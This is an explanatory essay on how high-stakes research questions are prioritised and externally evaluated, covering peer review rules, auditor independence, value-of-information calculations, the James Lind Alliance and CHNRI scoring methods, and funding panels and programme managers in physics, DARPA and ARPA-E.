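# How High-Stakes Research Questions Are Chosen and Externally Evaluated

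## What is being decided when research is chosen and evaluated?

Priority setting is an organised process for deciding which research questions to pursue first. Research evaluation, which comes later, means judging proposed research to decide whether it deserves funding, or completed research to decide whether others can rely on it. Governments, charities, universities, journals and companies all do some of both. Doing either badly matters most where a wrong answer could cause great harm, as in medicine, nuclear engineering, climate science and, more recently, AI safety, which is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems.

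Choosing and evaluating research involves four separate decisions: which question to study, whom to fund to study it, whether the finished work is sound, and whether anyone should act on it. People often use the phrase "peer review" as though one procedure settled all four, but a good answer to one does little to settle the others.

### Four decisions

*Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (Woods, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much different studies of an HIV self-testing programme in Malawi could improve the population's health. It measured the benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. A study of the programme's costs, finished within a year, could avert 67,000 DALYs, while a study of its outcomes could avert 12,000, and only if it ran alongside the programme.

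That answers which question to study, but not which team could run a good costing study, and a well-chosen team can still do the study badly. Even if the study were flawless, Malawi's health ministry would still have to decide whether self-testing is a better use of the money than the alternatives.

The importance of a research question and the quality of a study need to be judged separately. A well-conducted trial wastes resources if the information it collects is irrelevant to patients, doctors and policymakers, according to *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials*, and an important question does not make up for a bad trial. Some funders look for topics on which doctors' practice varies because they take variation as a sign of an open question. Minelli and Baio (2015) point out in *Value of Information* that practice also varies because doctors have not taken up existing findings,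 and another study won't fix that. They also object to ranking topics by disease burden, because the ranking can show a funder which areas are neglected but not what research to do within them. To decide that, the funder also needs some view of tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of money or effort is likely to produce.

Whether research is sound and what action to take on it are the hardest two questions to keep separate. The US Office of Management and Budget tried to separate them in its *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), which sets rules for federal agencies. Reviewers may say whether a scientific judgement is reasonable given the evidence, but they may not advise on how much uncertainty is acceptable or how much precaution to build in, because those choices belong to the government. This distinction is sensible but hard to maintain. A reviewer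 who writes "the evidence is insufficient" has usually assumed some threshold for sufficient evidence, and the right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### Kinds of review

Proposal review judges research before it is done, usually to decide whom to fund. Where applicants choose their own topics, it also determines which questions get studied, often without anyone having compared the questions directly. Reviewers have no results to judge, only a plan and a track record. Their scores are advisory. According to OMB, accountable officials usually make the final funding decision and also weigh other considerations.

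In journal peer review, specialists who had no part in a paper advise an editor on whether to publish it. The decision depends partly on whether the work is sound, but also on its importance and interest to the field, so a rejection is poor evidence that the work is wrong. Acceptance is also weaker evidence of soundness than it looks, because journals differ widely in how carefully they check papers and referees often don't receive the underlying data or models. For these reasons, OMB told agencies that journal publication is not enough by itself to justify skipping further review.

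External evaluation is any assessment of research by people outside the organisation that produced it. A commissioned evaluation is an external evaluation that someone requests, and usually pays for, to answer stated questions. These questions distinguish it from journal review, in which referees advise on whether a paper should be published. A commissioned evaluator can focus on the one assumption a decision depends on, or assess whether a result from one population should hold in another. OMB advises writing specific instructions before choosing the reviewers, while still inviting them to assess the work as a whole. A commissioned evaluation helps people decide whether the research is sound, and it can inform the decision whether to act on it without making that decision.

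A review of a whole institute examines how it picks its questions, runs its work and handles unwelcome findings. It helps a funder decide whether to renew support and outsiders decide how far to trust work that they cannot check piece by piece. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for similar reviews of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For instance, a company's publicly sold model may pass every test while the company runs a riskier one internally that no outsider has examined.

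In independent retesting, someone else repeats the measurement or reruns the analysis. This helps decide whether research is sound more directly than reading it does, because a careful reader may catch a bad inference but will rarely catch an invented number. Retesting only works for things that can be measured twice. An argument about how future AI systems will behave offers little to rerun, so a reviewer has to examine the reasoning instead.

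### What makes a question high-stakes

A question is high-stakes when a wrong answer would do serious harm and experience may not correct it in time. OMB has a workable test for the first condition. It reserves its strictest review for "highly influential" assessments, which are those that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any one year, or that are novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to several agencies. But the test doesn't consider whether an error would be discovered. A health ministry that underestimates the cost of a testing programme will see the mistake in its accounts within a year or two, and can stop the programme. If engineers wrongly conclude that a reactor design cannot melt down, the error may not be discovered until a reactor melts down.

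Most human habits for handling danger assume that people can learn from their mistakes and correct them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *Existential Risks* that trial and error shaped cultural attitudes to familiar disasters. He adds that there were probably no significant risks to humanity's survival before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from asteroid and comet impacts. Nobody has a record of past mistakes with such risks to learn from, so evaluators have to find in advance some of the errors that failure would normally reveal.

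Waiting for better evidence also carries risk. In its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, the law firm Wiggin describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI advances quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so policymakers either act on thin evidence or risk acting too late. OMB faced the same problem in 2005 and exempted time-sensitive health and safety findings from its review requirements. The exemption seems reasonable, but it means some high-stakes findings can be released with the least checking.

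### Who controls the reviewer

Reviewer independence is freedom from the control of those under review. It is better to break it into five questions than to treat it as a property that a reviewer has or lacks:

- Who selects the reviewer?
- Who pays?
- Who sets the scope?
- What may the reviewer see?
- Who controls publication?

The best evidence that it matters who selects and pays evaluators comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been hiring and paying their own auditors. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that 29% of audits under this system falsely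 reported a pollution reading as below the legal limit. The price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that auditors skipped some of them.

The experiment moved a random half of 473 plants to a new arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency made unannounced visits to remeasure a random sample of readings, with a 20% chance of a check, and in the second year auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to file a false report of compliance. The result held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors working under both systems at once, so honest firms replacing dishonest ones did not explain it. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

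The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot separate the effect of random selection from the effects of central payment and the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to check than most research claims, because a second team can go back within weeks and find out roughly what the right answer was.

Money can also compromise a reviewer less directly. OMB distinguishes scientists who won an agency's grant for their own idea in open competition from those who work for the agency under a consulting contract. It generally sees no problem with the grant-holders and some risk with the contractors. COGR's *Proposed OMB Guidelines*, a comment from an association of US research universities, describes the exclusion of agency-funded scientists as one of the most contentious issues in the drafting. The final rules favoured panels with the greatest expertise. Excluding funded scientists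 is harder in small fields, where a handful of funders may support nearly everyone who understands the subject, and a strict ban would leave independent reviewers who cannot judge the work. OMB's fallback is to use the conflicted expert and consider disclosing the conflict.

Even a neutrally selected and paid reviewer needs the right question and enough material to examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures of safety instead of just confirming the company's. They also give a sample conclusion for a light review, which reports no evidence of a dangerous cyberattack capability after three weeks of querying a model from outside. That conclusion could be true even if the review missed abilities that take more skill to draw out, or anything the company chose to hide. For highly influential assessments, OMB requires agencies to give reviewers the key studies, data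 and models.

Publication is the easiest of the five to overlook. OMB requires agencies to post the reviewers' names, their report and the agency's reply, but not who made which comment. By contrast, AI developers that give outsiders confidential access can substantially influence whether and when the findings are published, according to Brundage and colleagues. Even if every reviewer is honest, the public record can be biased if unfavourable reviews go unpublished.

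### What better information is worth

Whether a study or an evaluation is worth paying for depends on its value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after seeing its results rather than now. In an MIT lecture, Richard de Neufville calculates this by finding the best action and its expected value for each result the study might produce. He then weights each value by the chance of getting that result, adds them up, and subtracts the expected value of the best action without the study.

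Suppose a programme yields +100 if a claim is true and −60 if it is false, and the claim has a 50% chance of being true. Doing nothing yields 0. Acting now has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, so without further information the right choice is to act.

If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, its result will be favourable half the time, because the claim is as likely to be true as false.

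1. After a favourable result, the claim has an 80% chance of being true. Acting is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68.
2. After an unfavourable result, the chance is 20%. Acting is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −28, so it is better to do nothing and get 0.
3. Before the result is in, the decision is worth 0.5 × 68 + 0.5 × 0 = 34.

The study raises the value of the decision from 20 to 34, a gain of 14. For a study that is right 90% of the time, the same steps give 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 84 after a favourable result and 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 60 = −44 after an unfavourable one, so the decision is worth 0.5 × 84 + 0.5 × 0 = 42.

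| Study is right | Acting after a favourable result | Acting after an unfavourable result | Value of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 36 | 4 | 20 |
| 80% | 68 | −28 | 34 |
| 90% | 84 | −44 | 42 |
| 100% | 100 | −60 | 50 |

If an outside evaluation catches half of the 80% study's errors, it raises accuracy to 90% and is worth 42 − 34 = 8 units, before subtracting its cost. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a light audit of an AI developer costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. If each unit is worth $100,000 and both audits deliver the same gain in accuracy, 8 units would pay for the light audit but not the deeper one.

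The study in the 60% row carries information but is worth nothing, because acting remains the better choice whatever it finds. Acting is better as long as the claim has more than a 37.5% chance of being true, so only a result that pushes the chance below that threshold would change the decision. Woods and colleagues give a medical example in which a hypothetical programme costs $450,000 and its effect depends on an uncertain quantity, such as the share of patients who respond to treatment. That quantity could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.04 to 0.19, but the programme is worth funding anywhere above 0.07. Removing all doubt would avert only 59 DALYs in expectation, which justifies spending at most $17,800 on research for that one setting.

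Raising the stakes in this example makes evaluation more valuable. If the loss rises from 60 to 600 and nothing else changes, acting now has an expected value of −250, so the default becomes doing nothing. Even after a favourable result from the 80% study, acting is worth 80 − 120 = −40, so the study cannot justify acting and is worthless. If evaluation raises the study's accuracy to 90%, a favourable result makes acting worth 90 − 60 = 30. This happens half the time, so the evaluation is worth 15, up from 8 when the loss was 60.

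Delay, by contrast, reduces the benefit of evaluation. In the original example, if waiting for the evaluation shrinks every payoff by about 19%, the 42 falls to 34 and the benefit is gone.

Funders could use this calculation to rank studies or to choose which finished papers to evaluate, but few do. In 2015 Minelli and Baio saw no real barriers left to using the method, but found that research funders had taken it up far less than the agencies that decide which treatments to pay for. Five years later, Woods and colleagues were less optimistic. They built a spreadsheet because the advanced versions often demand more time and resources than funders have. A health economist can often draw on earlier trials and cost data, but for a claim that some training method will keep a future AI system under control, the 50% and the −60 would both be somebody's judgement. The result is sensitive to both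 numbers. If confidence in the claim starts at 80% instead of 50%, with the original payoffs, the 80% study is worth nothing, and the evaluation that improves it is worth 2.8 instead of 8.

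## How can many people's views be turned into a list of priorities?

A funder that cannot quantify a study's value can still ask many people for their judgement and combine the answers. Health research has two well-developed methods for this. The James Lind Alliance, a British programme founded in 2003, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. In the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method, which researchers began developing in 2005 with World Bank money, experts privately score a long list of questions against fixed criteria.

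Most priority setting is less formal. *Ethics and health research priority setting* cites a count of 2,145 research priorities that technical programmes at the World Health Organization (WHO) set between 2002 and 2017. Only 30 came from a CHNRI exercise. Most of the programmes consulted experts, often alongside a literature review.

### Ten questions from patients and clinicians

In 2000, Tallon and colleagues reported that, for arthritis of the knee, patients and clinicians wanted better evidence on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping, while the vast majority of published studies tested drugs. This finding was an important stimulus for the Alliance's creation, according to Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*.

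Each condition gets its own "priority setting partnership". Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, describe how one works:

1. Patients, carers and clinicians form a steering group with an adviser from the Alliance. Whoever pays must have no commercial interest in the topic.
2. A survey asks people which questions about the condition they would like research to answer.
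3. The team merges similar answers into a long list of 40 to 70 questions and removes any that research has already settled.
4. A second survey cuts the list to between 20 and 30.
5. A workshop chooses the top ten.
6. The partnership publishes both the shortlist and the top ten, then tries to interest funders and researchers in them.

To check the questions against existing evidence, the team looks for systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the research on a question. A question stays on the list if no reliable review from the past three years addresses it, or if such a review leaves the answer uncertain. Crowe and colleagues explain that a review counts as uncertain when its confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, includes the possibility of no effect. This test is blunt, because a very large trial that finds almost exactly no effect also produces such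 an interval, even though it has largely answered the question.

At the workshop, small groups discuss the shortlist and rank it in up to three rounds. After each round, the organisers combine the groups' rankings, and the next round starts from the combined order. They also move people between groups at least once. Finally, everyone meets to agree on the final ten. Neutral facilitators share out speaking time so that professionals don't dominate.

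This process can reveal questions that researchers would have missed. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a British network of respiratory researchers, said that without the asthma partnership nobody would have identified breathing exercises as a subject with so much support. A randomised trial of the exercises followed.

### Scores from experts

In the CHNRI method, experts submit their scores without discussing them or seeing anyone else's. Igor Rudan, who led the method's development, objects to discussion because the organisers or a few forceful participants can sway everyone else (part IV of the series *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Rudan, 2016). But scoring separately also prevents the experts from learning from each other. At an Alliance workshop, by contrast, a patient can explain to a surgeon why a side effect matters, and the surgeon can change his ranking.

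Rudan, Gibson and colleagues (2008), in *Setting Priorities in Global Child Health Research Investments*, describe the full procedure. A small team representing the funders chooses the population, the disease, the time frame, how much risk to accept, and the criteria. Experts then help draw up a list of research questions and score each one. Rudan and colleagues recommend five criteria, with three yes-or-no questions for each.

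| Criterion | What the experts judge |
|---|---|
| Answerability | Is the question well framed, could a study answer it, and would the study get ethical approval? |
| Effectiveness | Would the resulting treatment or programme work under ideal conditions and in practice, and is the evidence for thinking so good? |
| Deliverability | Could the health system deliver it, afford it and sustain it? |
| Maximum burden reduction | Could it remove at least 5% of the disease burden? At least 10%? At least 15%? |
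| Equity | Does the disease mainly affect the underprivileged, would they benefit most, and would the research narrow the gap in the long term? |

An expert answers 1 for yes, 0 for no, and 0.5 if informed but undecided. Experts who don't know enough to judge leave the answer blank, and the organisers ignore blanks:

criterion score = sum of the answers ÷ number of answers that are not blank

If four experts answer 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the score is 2.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625. A fifth expert who leaves a blank does not change it, whereas counting the blank as a "no" would pull the score down to 0.5. (In a real exercise, the sum runs over all three questions for the criterion.)

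The overall score is the average of the criterion scores. If the five scores are 0.625, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.75, the overall score is 3.425 ÷ 5 = 0.685.

Patients, funders and members of the public don't score the research questions, but they can say how much each criterion matters by dividing an imaginary $100 among the five. The overall score then becomes a weighted average:

overall score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅)

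where each s is a criterion score and each w is the average number of dollars people gave that criterion. Rudan and colleagues use weights of 15, 15, 15, 30 and 25 in their own illustration. The table below applies them to the question just scored (A) and an invented rival (B).

| | Answerability | Effectiveness | Deliverability | Burden | Equity | Equal weights | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
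| Weight | 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 25 | | |
| Question A | 0.625 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.685 | 0.671 |
| Question B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.700 | 0.643 |

With equal weights, B comes first because it is easier to answer and its results would be easier to deliver. If burden and equity count for more, A moves ahead of B. The people who set the weights can also set a minimum score for each criterion, and a minimum of 0.40 for burden would eliminate B. Weights only reorder a list when the questions do well on different criteria, so they often have less effect than one might expect. In the illustration by Rudan and colleagues, weighting changes a question's score from 70% to 69.5%.

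The organisers also report how much the experts agreed. Rudan and colleagues originally recommended kappa, a statistic that adjusts agreement for chance. *Neonatal survival in complex humanitarian emergencies*, a later exercise, rejects kappa as unsuitable for this kind of data and uses "average expert agreement" instead. To calculate it, the organisers find the share of experts who gave the most common answer to each question, then average those shares. For answers of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the share is 0.5. If the shares for two other questions are 0.75 and 1, the average expert agreement across all three is 0.75.

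A high agreement score doesn't mean that the experts liked an idea, since a unanimous "no" counts as perfect agreement. The score also depends only on how many experts gave the most common answer, so 1, 1, 0 and 0 gets the same 0.5 as 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* proposes a version based on entropy, a measure of how widely answers are spread, which gives 0.50 for the first set and about 0.35 for the second. Neither version counts a split between yes and no as more disagreement than a split between yes and undecided, although a funder would want to know the difference.

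### How many scorers are enough

Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, tested whether a different group of experts would have produced a different list. They used an exercise in which 91 people had scored 205 research ideas on newborn health. At each of several panel sizes from 15 to 90, they drew 1,000 random samples of scorers, allowing the same person to appear more than once. They compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the full panel's.

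In a typical sample of 15 scorers, 12 of the top 20 ideas were also in the full panel's top 20, compared with about two expected by chance. The overlap rose to 15 ideas with 55 scorers, but only to 16 with 90. Fewer scorers were needed to approximate the full panel's ranking of all 205 ideas. With 45 scorers, the typical correlation between the two rankings was 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order.

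Yoshida and colleagues conclude that opinion stabilizes with 45 to 55 experts, but they chose the standard of 15 shared ideas out of 20 arbitrarily. A list that meets it can still have five ideas in its top 20 that the full panel would have left out. The correlation can also be high when a panel separates the good ideas from the poor ones but ranks the good ones in a different order from the full panel, and that order is mostly what matters to a funder with money for only five projects.

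The test also used only one data set. Rudan (2025) goes further in a history of the method, *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, claiming that after 45 to 55 knowledgeable people have scored, adding hundreds more can no longer change the ranking significantly. He says that an independent group has replicated the finding. But the 2016 analysis had only 91 people, so it cannot show how adding hundreds more would affect the ranking.

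Many exercises have used fewer scorers than this. By Rudan's count, the first 50 exercises had an average of 48 scorers. In the first national exercise, on child health in South Africa, six experts scored 63 ideas.

A stable ranking can also be wrong. Rudan describes an experiment in which about 200 specialists answered questions with known numerical answers. Their average answer was very close to the truth in their own field but badly wrong in another specialist field. He takes this as a reason to leave the scoring to experts and find other roles for everyone else. That makes sense for a criterion like answerability, because experts know more than patients about what a study can do. It is less convincing for deciding which outcomes matter, because patients have the relevant knowledge. And as Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge, opinions about what research will achieve can't be checked against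 known answers.

### Who was asked

Adding scorers reduces random variation, but it does not help if the organisers have invited the wrong mix of people. In the newborn health exercise, researchers and non-researchers shared only 10 of their top 20 ideas, and scorers in high-income countries shared only 8 with scorers in low- and middle-income countries. Some of that gap is noise, because small groups produce less stable lists. But scorers in the two sets of countries also gave different scores overall. On a 100-point scale, the median score for burden reduction was 32 among scorers in high-income countries and 54 among the others. For equity, the medians were 48 and 72.

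People who reply may also differ from those who don't. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method: VII* gives typical response rates of 30% to 70%, and some exercises have lower rates. *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development* reports that 74 of the 348 experts asked for ideas replied. Yoshida and colleagues regard non-response as potentially very important but did not study it.

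The organisers shape the list before anyone scores it by choosing the time frame and the criteria. Most of the first 50 exercises asked what research could achieve within ten years, and Rudan reports that this favoured studies of how to deliver existing treatments. Exercises that looked 20 or 30 years ahead gave more weight to discovering new treatments. In *A WHO global research priority agenda for wasting and nutritional oedema*, a question counted as answerable only if researchers could finish the work by 2030. The same exercise dropped the burden criterion. Only a third of the first 50 exercises kept the original five criteria unchanged.

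The lists are still useful, but a single ranking can hide a disagreement that the funder ought to see. One remedy is to publish separate lists for groups that disagree, as a WHO exercise on medication safety did for high-income countries and for low- and middle-income ones. Alliance lists have the same weakness. The organisers record voters' age and gender to see who shaped the shortlist, but the final ten priorities still depend on who comes to the workshop.

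### What averaging does to unusual ideas

Suppose ten experts judge two ideas on one criterion. Four endorse the first and six reject it, so it scores 0.4. All ten are undecided about the second, so it scores 0.5 and ranks higher, although nobody endorsed it. A funder hoping for a few large successes might reasonably prefer the first, especially if the four who endorsed it know the subject best.

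The answer scale makes this worse because experts can say that success is likely or unlikely, but not how likely. If all ten experts think an idea has a 20% chance of working, they may all answer "no", and the idea gets a zero, the same score as one with no chance. The questions about disease burden go no higher than a 15% reduction, so a vaccine that could eliminate a disease scores no higher on that criterion than a treatment that could remove a sixth of its burden. Long shots are worth funding because of the size of the possible gain, and the standard scoring discards most of that information.

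Averaging across criteria can also rank an idea with one serious weakness too high. Research has to succeed at every step before it improves anyone's health, but an idea that scores 0.1 for answerability and 0.9 on everything else averages 0.74, ahead of both A and B in the earlier table. A minimum score for answerability would rule it out.

In the method's defence, *Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19* argues that people propose bolder ideas when colleagues can't see who proposed them, and that junior experts feel less pressure to agree with senior ones. Organisers can also add novelty as a criterion. In 2008, Rudan and colleagues believed that health research was already tilting towards expensive, high-risk projects, in which case some bias against them might be welcome. Rudan also insists that the scores are meant to inform funders' investment decisions, not determine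 them.

That last reply seems only partly right to me, because people tend to start at the top of a ranked list. A funder could spend most of its budget that way and reserve some for ideas that experts disagree about, which it can find by looking at the individual answers rather than the averages.

### What happens to the lists

Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments named in the priorities of the first 14 Alliance partnerships with those in samples of clinical trials that recruited in the UK and were registered between 2003 and 2012. The table gives the figures from their correction.

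| Type of treatment | Alliance priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, service delivery, diet and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The mismatch is large, even among trials that no company funded. Many of the trials began before the lists existed, so it doesn't show that researchers ignored the lists. The comparison may also exaggerate the mismatch, because studies of how to organise care are less likely to appear in a trial registry. Crowe and colleagues suggest that researchers favour drug trials partly because they are simpler to design and interpret than trials of, say, a psychological therapy.

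*Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* found that only about 20% of clinical research on kidney disease addressed the top ten questions of patients on or nearing dialysis. Four of the ten questions received almost no attention.

It is harder to establish how many listed priorities later got funding. In 2020, when more than 100 partnerships had produced lists with the Alliance, Staley and colleagues knew of no formal audit of them. Instead, they interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships. Funders said that a list was one of many influences on their decisions, along with their remit, current policy and the views of their review panels. Partnerships had more success when their members committed to follow-up work, such as turning broad topics into questions a study could answer. The Lyme disease partnership could not recruit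 any clinical researchers to its steering group, and seven years later no UK research had addressed its priorities.

Researchers are more likely to act on a list they wrote themselves. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that studies have now addressed most of the priorities that a network of emergency researchers published in 2015. The network's members had suggested the questions without input from patients or families, and the list then guided the network's research. The authors acknowledge that members may have had their own research agendas, so some of the studies might have happened without the list.

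Counting grants that match a list can also be misleading. *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance Children's Cancer Priority Setting Partnership Priorities?* found that every study it examined matched at least one priority. The first priority, "effective and kinder" treatments, was the main aim of 289 studies, and £94.2 million of funding was linked to it. But almost any study of a cancer treatment would fit that description, and a funder that had never seen the list would probably have spent its money in much the same way.

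Even if a list caused a question to be funded, that would not show the question was a good one, because funders can be persuaded to support a popular question whose answer changes nothing. A better test would compare the top ten with the questions that narrowly missed it, both on whether they attracted funding and on whether the results changed how doctors treat patients. This comparison is possible because the Alliance publishes the shortlist as well as the top ten.

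## What happens when an expert panel or a programme manager chooses?

An Alliance workshop or a CHNRI exercise can list priorities without fitting them into a budget, so someone still has to divide the money. Some funders give that job to a panel of experts who negotiate a plan, and others give it to one manager who can overrule everyone else's advice. A few choose scientists instead of projects and let them decide what to study.

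### Plans for a whole field

About once every ten years, US astronomers draw up a joint plan through the National Academies, which advise the government on science. In these "decadal surveys", research groups submit papers making the case for their projects, panels of specialists assess them by topic, and a steering committee turns the panels' advice into recommendations. Outside engineers estimate the cost of the largest projects, because a team that wants a telescope has an incentive to quote a low price. Around the middle of the decade, another committee reviews progress.

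US particle physicists plan in two stages, according to *Comment for the SCAC Facilities Subcommittee* (Akerib, de Gouvêa and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the field's professional society. In the first, a two-year exercise called "Snowmass", physicists propose ideas and write up the case for them. In the second, the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5) ranks the projects for the two agencies that pay for most of them, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

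The latest plan, P5's *Exploring the Quantum Universe* (2024), had to fit two budgets the agencies set in advance. The larger one followed the spending levels in a 2022 law and then grew by 3% a year, enough to match assumed inflation. The smaller one grew by 2% a year, so by the tenth year it would buy about 8% less than in the first. The projects physicists had proposed at Snowmass would have cost many times the larger budget.

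P5 sorted the proposals by size. For medium and large projects, it considered scientific merit first and then how mature the design was. Large projects (over $250 million) also had to be unique, lead the world and have the potential to overturn existing theory. A subcommittee of project experts gave each one an expected cost range and reviewed its schedule and risks. These experts were independent of the project teams, but they too came from the physics community.

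Some proposals failed because they cost too much. A US machine for producing Higgs bosons would have needed a budget several times larger, so P5 recommended contributing to one in Europe or Japan. Spec-S5, a proposed survey of distant galaxies, failed because P5 thought the proposal, including its cost estimate, was not ready, although it endorsed the scientific aims.

The order of priorities could also depend on the budget. DUNE, a neutrino experiment under construction in the US, had proposed a more powerful beam and a third underground detector. P5 would put the stronger beam first if there was enough money, and the detector first if there was less. Either upgrade would eventually yield the same amount of data from the beam, but the detector could also study neutrinos from exploding stars and was more likely to attract foreign partners. A survey that asks people to score the two upgrades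 separately would not show that their order depends on the budget.

P5's highest priority under either budget was to finish and run the projects already under way. Physicists and foreign partners can therefore commit decades of work to an experiment without fearing that the next panel will drop it, but each panel also inherits most of its predecessor's choices. In 2019, halfway through the previous plan, P5's parent committee reviewed progress and found that the agencies were carrying out many of the recommendations. Such a review is a useful check on the agencies, but it can't show whether the panel recommended the right projects.

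### The project that came first

P5 ranked CMB-S4 first among five major new projects. Its telescopes in Chile and at the South Pole would have studied the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the big bang, for evidence that the universe expanded extremely fast in its first moments. The collaboration had more than 500 members at over 115 institutions, according to *CMB S4 Closeout Seminar* (2025), a talk at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL). The 2020 decadal survey in astronomy, quoted on the blog telescoper, had also recommended the project. Another advisory report rated it "ready to initiate construction", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), which put the cost at about $800 million.

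The project lasted less than two years after P5 ranked it first. Scientific American's *The U.S. Just Axed Its Boldest Cosmology Experiment in Generations* describes how it ended. In May 2024, NSF, which runs the US station at the South Pole, told the team that it could not build there because buildings were sinking into the snow and the station had too little electrical power and too few beds. In June 2025 the team proposed a version in Chile only, at roughly half the cost, with combined results expected around 2040. A month later both agencies withdrew their support. In their statement, which CMB-S4 published in full, they still called research on the microwave background a priority.

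So P5's scientific judgement survived, but its plan depended on a site that wasn't available. Akerib and colleagues call the constraints at the Pole "unexpected" and say that NSF raised them shortly after P5 reported, but they were not entirely new. Scientific American reports that a government panel set up in 2011 had warned about the ageing buildings, including a warehouse where forklifts fell through the floor, and that NSF paused new projects at the Pole in 2023, the year P5 made its ranking. P5 knew how much depended on the site, since it described telescopes at the Pole as critical to the project's goals. An independent estimate of what a telescope costs does little to protect a project unless someone also establishes that the station can house and power the telescope.

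Budget pressure also contributed, and a panel can do little about that. Over 3,200 US scientists had signed a statement supporting P5's plan. Such agreement helps an agency, which would otherwise hear from dozens of rival teams, and it gives the losing teams a reason to accept the result. But most of the signers work in the field that the plan would fund, so their support is little evidence of whether the money would do more good in, say, materials science, a comparison nobody had asked P5 to make.

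The system for deciding on P5's other choices has also changed. By September 2026, a new DOE subcommittee was considering the second phase of DUNE and the overseas Higgs machine, each of which would cost the US about $1 billion. The fourth project, a dark matter detector, wasn't on its list of candidates, and the fifth was a matter for NSF. P5's parent committee no longer exists, and AIP reports that scientists doubt whether DOE's smaller replacement can do this kind of planning. Akerib and colleagues told the subcommittee that their field needs some way to adjust its priorities when discoveries point in new directions, which a once-a-decade plan does not provide.

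### Giving one person the decision

The US military's research agency, DARPA, hires scientists and engineers for short terms and lets them choose what to fund. They can ask outsiders for advice but don't have to follow it. In 2009 the US began funding a sister agency for energy, ARPA-E, on the same principle. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, explain how its programme directors work:

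1. A director joins for a three-year term and designs a programme around a technical target.
2. Researchers send in short concept papers. After outside experts have reviewed them, the agency encourages some of the applicants to write full proposals.
3. Another set of outside experts scores each full proposal, and the applicants may reply.
4. The director recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.
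5. The agency and the winning teams negotiate milestones and a budget, and the director manages the projects.

Directors can't make a career at the agency, so they have little reason to build a record of safe choices there. Fixed terms may also create conflicts of interest, since directors will soon be looking for jobs in the industry or field they have been funding. ARPA-E handles the most direct conflicts by passing the proposal to another director.

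DARPA's managers traditionally test an idea with a set of questions named after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s. What are you trying to do, in plain language? How do people do it now, and what limits them? What is new in your approach, and why should it work? Who would benefit, what are the risks, how much will it cost and how long will it take? The last question is which midterm and final "exams" would show whether the project is succeeding.

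ARPA-E's programme on batteries for electric cars had unusually concrete answers to the Heilmeier questions. Battery systems then cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour, and the programme's target was $250 or less, along with minimum targets for energy stored per kilogram and per litre. Targets like these make it easier to stop a project, because a team can fail to meet them. The questions work less well when nobody can say in advance what would count as success, as with much basic research.

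Managers can use milestones to end a project early and spend the money elsewhere, but they may not do so often. In Goldstein and Kearney's sample of completed ARPA-E projects, the average project was supposed to last 2.2 years and took 2.7, while the average award grew from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. Extensions therefore outweighed cuts overall, though there could still have been many early terminations.

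The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also appoints programme directors for fixed terms and gives them wide discretion. In *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, written while the government was still setting up ARIA, Buck (2022) asked how it and similar new agencies would know, five or ten years later, whether they had made any difference. He advised them to vary how they choose projects, because a funder that chooses every project in the same way has nothing to compare its results with. ARIA could, for example, let directors pick most projects and fund a random sample of the rest.

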